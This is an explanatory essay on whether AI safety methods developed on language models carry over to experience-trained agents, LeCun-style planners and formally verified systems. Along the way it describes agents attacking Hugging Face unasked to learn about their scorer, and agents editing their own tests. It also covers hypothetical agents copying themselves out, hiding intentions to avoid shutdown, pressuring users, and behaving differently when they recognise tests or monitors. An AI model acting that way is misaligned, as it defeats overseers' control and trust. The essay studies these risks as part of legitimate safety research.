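### Ruthenis's claim that current models provide almost no data

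Thane Ruthenis argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) that people use "AI" for two classes of system. The first is whatever current training methods produce. The second is systems that can model the world and plan in it as people do, but with much more processing power and different values. Humans are the only known examples of anything like the second class. On this view, inferring the behaviour of a powerful planner from a language model is like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win moral arguments with people.

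Ruthenis accepted that language models were basically safe and would stay so even at a thousand times the scale, but argued that the limits that made them safe would prevent them from founding new fields of science. A company that wanted a more capable system would eventually remove those limits. In one scenario, developers correctly conclude that language models do not scheme, make what looks like a small change to the architecture, and keep relying on that conclusion after it has stopped being true.

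Critics objected to the words "nearly no data", pointing out that people who studied small image classifiers around 2010 learned things about neural networks that later proved useful for language models. A reviewer of the essay added that current systems probably capture some of the human brain's key algorithms, and that a model trained to predict text written by people who make plans might learn to plan. Ruthenis later conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but maintained that the limits of current models are weak evidence about the limits of a more general AI.

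In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, agents of a kind that Ruthenis considered basically safe organised an attack that nobody had asked for. The two classes therefore overlap more than Ruthenis allowed, and studying those agents does provide data about dangerous AI. But developers had reached that point partly by adding long reinforcement learning and tools to models that earlier seemed harmless, which resembles the scenario of the small change. Ruthenis had also accepted that language models with added software might no longer count as mere language models. The essay is more convincing as a warning against reusing old conclusions than as a reason to ignore current evidence.

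AI could still be dangerous even if language models plateaued. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* points out that the case for serious risk from AI is much older than language models. Someone who thinks language models will soon stop improving can reasonably expect dangerous AI to arrive later, but has no obvious reason to expect it to be less dangerous.

### What human text contributes

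In 2019 prominent researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, were still debating whether an AI could ever learn human values. According to Transformer, training on human text has since changed many researchers' views. One of them, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, thinks this training gives models a fairly natural understanding of human values. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, thinks current models are more aligned than he expected. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

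Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way he thinks the brain does, also believes that human text makes language models friendlier. He argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this happens because the models' first stage of training turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that learns to predict the word "sorry" also becomes more likely to output it, so it copies people without needing a motive.

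In an agent that learns by reinforcement, unlike in a language model, predicting an observation does not produce an action. The observations might be camera images, for example, and the actions motor commands. If the agent sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that he wants ice cream and that people who queue get some, but this gives it no reason to queue unless queueing serves something it already values. Byrnes thinks that most people also have an innate drive to fit in and to care about others. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that would give an agent this drive.

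Understanding what people value is different from valuing it. A model trained on text has a head start on both, because it learns what people value and imitates people who mostly act on those values. An agent trained only by reinforcement could learn to predict people very well and remain indifferent to them.

The loss of human text would also change the meaning of a safety test. Suppose a test passes every friendly system, and also half of the indifferent ones, because cooperating happens to suit them. If a developer starts with a 90% belief that a system is friendly, a pass should raise that to

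0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 95%.

If the developer starts out only 10% confident, the same result raises that confidence to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%. The test runs on both systems and catches the same share of indifferent systems in each case, but it supports a conclusion of safety for only one of the two.

Both sides of the dispute rely on the influence of human text. Supporters of transfer need that influence, or a replacement for it, if their good results with chat models are to recur in other kinds of AI. Byrnes uses it to explain why those results should not reassure anyone about a system that learns in another way. How much optimism people draw from language models should therefore depend on how likely future systems are to keep learning from human text.

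### Silver and Sutton's agents

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed in 2025 that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Their agents would act over long periods rather than in short conversations, get their rewards from measurable effects in the world, and plan and reason in ways that need not follow human thinking. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

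Silver and Sutton propose controlling these agents with a neural network that turns a user's request into a reward, using measurements from the world. For the request "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to match. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

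Byrnes objects that an agent could raise such a reward without doing what the user wanted. It might attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop them from turning the agent off. The satisfaction reports would probably reveal the paint shaker trick, but a capable enough agent could pressure the user into giving good reports. Defenders of the plan can reply that a young agent would be too weak to do this, and that users would punish its early attempts.

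That reply leaves the problem of goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes expects such agents to use a critic to estimate future reward, as the CoinRun agent did. A common way to train one is

new V = V + α(r + V′ − V),

where V is the estimate for the present situation, r is the reward received on the next step, V′ is the estimate for the situation after it, and α sets the speed of learning. If V is 4, r is 0, V′ is 10 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 4.6. The critic gradually becomes accurate about situations the agent has experienced.

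When the agent considers a plan it has never tried, it has only the critic's estimate to go on. If the critic predicts a reward of 8 for continuing to work and 12 for the agent copying itself to an outside computer, the agent copies itself. The actual reward may be −50, and the critic will then learn from the error, but the copy will already exist. Critics have been wrong in practice, as when the CoinRun critic learned a substitute for the coin.

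People can acquire goals that conflict with their own reward system. In Byrnes's example, someone avoids a drug that their brain would find highly rewarding, because they do not want to become addicted. Some people with an alcohol addiction take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. This seems admirable in a person, but a developer who relies on the reward to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

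Developers who see such behaviour now turn the agent off, change the reward or training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents can anticipate it. An agent good at planning would treat a likely shutdown as an obstacle and might hide its intentions until developers could no longer stop it. Demonstrations could therefore keep improving for years while the underlying problem remained unsolved.

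Byrnes's conclusion that such agents would be callous by default depends on their learning little from human text. Silver and Sutton want experience to dominate, but a company could save a lot of time by starting from a language model. Reinforcement learning would then weaken the influence of that text but might not eliminate it. Researchers could study this now by giving copies of one language model increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and testing how they treat people when kindness isn't rewarded.

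### LeCun's planner with guardrails

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a planner with a learned world model in 2022. If s is the predicted state of the world and a is an action, the planner chooses a sequence of actions to minimise

Σ [task cost(s_t) + guardrail cost(s_t)], with s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t),

where f is the world model. The user can change the task, but the engineers build in the guardrails, such as a high cost for a robot arm that moves a knife near a person.

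A planner with safety terms in its cost function has an advantage over a chat model, because a prompt cannot delete those terms. A chat model's safety depends on trained habits, which a cleverly worded prompt can sometimes get around. Engineers could also build in uncertainty about what people want, which gives the planner a reason to accept shutdown in the off-switch game.

The guardrail is hard to connect to the world. The predicted state is a list of numbers that the network has learned, and no single number stands for "a person is near the knife". Engineers would have to train a detector for this, and the detector could miss, for example, a person under a blanket. The planner's search makes such failures more serious. Suppose the detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each dangerous plan, and dangerous plans finish the task faster than safe ones. If the planner evaluates 10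 dangerous plans, the chance that the detector misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If it evaluates 1,000, the chance is over 99.99%. The planner will then pick a plan that the detector missed, because that plan appears safe and finishes the task faster.

This is the kind of specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues catalogued, and a better planner makes it worse. LeCun's design also includes a trained critic that estimates costs beyond the planner's horizon, so the critic has the same problem with untried plans. Byrnes also called the alignment problem unsolved in the title of an earlier essay replying to LeCun's proposal.

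The methods developed on language models would apply to both designs in part.

| Method | Agent that learns from experience | Planner with guardrails | Conclusion that would no longer follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Testers can run them in a realistic simulation | Testers can also compare the predicted outcomes with the actual ones | Kind behaviour comes from a character learned from people |
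| Probes and sparse autoencoders | They need access to the network and new labelled examples | They can be trained on the predicted states | A concept found in text models will appear here in a similar form |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | It works only if the agent plans in words | It needs a translator from predicted states into words or images | A record without a harmful plan means that no such plan exists |
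| Human feedback | It is already part of the proposed reward | It can train a cost or a detector | Staying close to the original model keeps behaviour familiar |
| Moving the goal after training, as in CoinRun | It applies directly | It can test whether the detectors work in new conditions | A correct reward or a written guardrail guarantees the intended goal |

### Behavioural tests that a system can recognise

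Because architecture causes so many of these difficulties, some researchers look for safety methods that do not depend on it. Behavioural tests come closest in practice, and testers can use the number of consecutive passes to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so after 3,000 passes in a row a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

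The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. An agent that recognises tests can pass all 3,000 and still misbehave afterwards. It need not be malicious, since training may have rewarded different behaviour in situations that look like tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote less of its reasoning when told about a monitor, so mentioning oversight can already change what a model reveals. A very different AI might be better or worse at recognising tests, and developers would have to find out which before relying on its test results.

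Testers can make simulations more realistic, hide tests among ordinary tasks, or look for internal signs that the system has noticed a test. Looking for internal signs requires interpretability tools, which depend on the system's architecture. A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, because an agent that uses a stolen password in a test has shown that it will do so in at least one situation, whatever its design.

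### Formal guarantees and incomplete world models

A mathematical proof could cover situations that nobody has tested. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or another checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that model. The verifier can often check the AI's proposed actions instead of its internal workings, so the same method could apply to a language model, an agent trained through experience, or a planner.

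Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a moving person. It starts to brake when someone comes within 3 metres, takes one second to stop, and travels half a metre in that time. If people move at no more than 2 metres per second, the gap shrinks by at most 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres, and the robot stops in time. This proof holds whatever network steers the robot, provided that the braking system obeys the rule. But someone running at 5 metres per second would cover the 3 metres before the robot stopped. The proof's logic is correct, but its world model wrongly assumes that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second.

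A proof about a model limits the real risk only if people can also limit the chance that the model is wrong:

real risk ≤ risk proved in the model + chance that reality departs from the model in a way that matters.

If the proved risk is one in a million but there is a 1% chance that reality departs from the world model used in the proof, the total risk could be as high as about 1%. Engineers can reduce that chance in a fenced warehouse. Reducing it is much harder for an AI that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to include how they might react to persuasion.

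The specification has a similar problem. It is easy to measure whether an AI has come into contact with a person, but a rule against manipulating people relies on concepts that people struggle to define. Language models could help write both the world model and the specification, which would be an indirect form of transfer, but their mistakes could then enter the proof's assumptions. Formal guarantees are most promising for narrow physical or digital tasks, where engineers can measure the important quantities and keep the AI within known limits.

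### Wentworth's search for lasting principles

A third approach is to look for general principles instead of tests or proofs about particular systems. John Wentworth's *Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm* (2022) uses a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918 as an example to follow. She showed that each symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws stay the same over time, for example, energy is conserved. Her proof covered only classical physics and did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did, and it helped physicists work out the new theory.

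One of Wentworth's candidates is the Telephone Theorem, the result that when information passes through a long enough chain, each part of it is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. Suppose a yes-or-no message has a 1% chance of flipping at each relay. After 100 relays, it is correct only (1 + 0.98^100)/2 ≈ 57% of the time, and with more relays this falls toward 50%, no better than a guess. Only information that the relays copy without such errors survives over a long distance. Wentworth expects some version of this to hold even if later theories define information and distance differently.

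Wentworth cited interpretability research as a warning. Chris Olah's team had learned a lot about networks for images, then had to restart almost from zero when the field moved to transformers. Wentworth predicted that this would happen again at the next change, and advised researchers to look for tools that work on both image and text models.

Evidence since then suggests that safety methods carry over better than Wentworth feared, at least across modest changes. Probes, steering and the tuned lens worked on Mamba, and researchers adapted SAEs to diffusion models without starting from scratch. But these networks also learned from human text, so the result may not extend to an agent trained on sensor readings. Wentworth also expected the next paradigm within five years, by early 2027. Companies have added long reinforcement learning, tools and, in some cases, diffusion, but their leading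 systems are still language models. Whether these additions count as a new paradigm depends on how large a change the term requires.

General principles are durable but lack detail. A developer cannot use the Telephone Theorem to work out whether a particular model is lying. Researchers also have no reliable way to recognise a lasting principle in advance, and Wentworth mostly recommends trusting one's judgement and favouring what is simple and general. One good candidate for a lasting principle is that a stronger search finds more gaps in an objective, because this holds for the boat-racing agent, for coding agents and for LeCun's planner. Developers can use it to decide where to look for problems, but they still need tests and tools to find them.

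### The assumptions that Krakovna and Leike rated

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike, then both safety researchers at DeepMind, tried to estimate how much AI safety research depended on the machine learning of the time. Starting from the foldl.me post that had raised the worry about a paradigmatic gap, they listed assumptions that might become obsolete. They gave each one two scores from 1 to 10, for how much safety work relied on it and how likely it was to hold for general AI. They described the scores as quick intuitive judgements. Their audience suggested adding the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment.

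| Assumption | Their view in 2018 | What has happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns by acting and receiving rewards | Safety work relies on it strongly, and they would be very surprised if general AI did not fit | Partly held. Language models learn first from text, and developers then add reinforcement learning |
| Actions come from a set of separate options | Safety work relies on it strongly, but it may not last | Held for most models, which choose from a list of tokens. Latent reasoning would weaken it |
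| Training ends before use begins | Useful for early work and easy to move beyond | Mostly held, since deployed models normally keep fixed weights |
| Training adjusts a set of parameters by small steps | Work on designing objectives does not depend on it | Held, so nobody has really tested whether that work is independent of it |
| An agent is separate from its environment | Safety work relies on it a lot, and it is moderately likely to hold | Weakened. Agents can edit their own tests, and some attacked Hugging Face to learn about their scorer |

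They have so far proved too pessimistic about separate actions. They thought researchers would find good ways to turn continuous actions into separate ones, and tokens now serve much of that purpose for language. They were also confident that researchers could easily move beyond a fixed period of training, but this remains largely untested. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* predicted in 2025 that a small model that constantly updates its weights would match GPT-4 within six months. That deadline has passed, and the leading public models still do most of their learning before release.

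A participant in the discussion gave a reason to expect the current assumptions to last: if there are several ways to build general AI, the one with the most money and effort behind it is likely to succeed first. This reasoning has held up well since 2018, though little on the list pointed to the method that attracted the money.

Krakovna and Leike also answered the comparison with horses and cars. People in the age of horses could have invented brakes and seat belts, or imagined extremely fast horses and proposed roads without pedestrians. They might also have worried, wrongly, that high speed itself would injure the body. Krakovna and Leike thought preparing early was worth a few wasted precautions.

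The most important change, which was not on the list, was that training on text gave models many safety-relevant concepts before any human feedback began. In 2018, most work on objectives took for granted that an AI would know nothing about people except what its reward or its human trainers taught it. Krakovna and Leike considered one of the best arguments for learning from human feedback to be that it might supply some of these concepts without extra work. Leike, who now leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. If an agent learned mostly from its own experience, researchers would lose a second advantage, the concepts that models learn from text, and the 2018 assumption would apply again.
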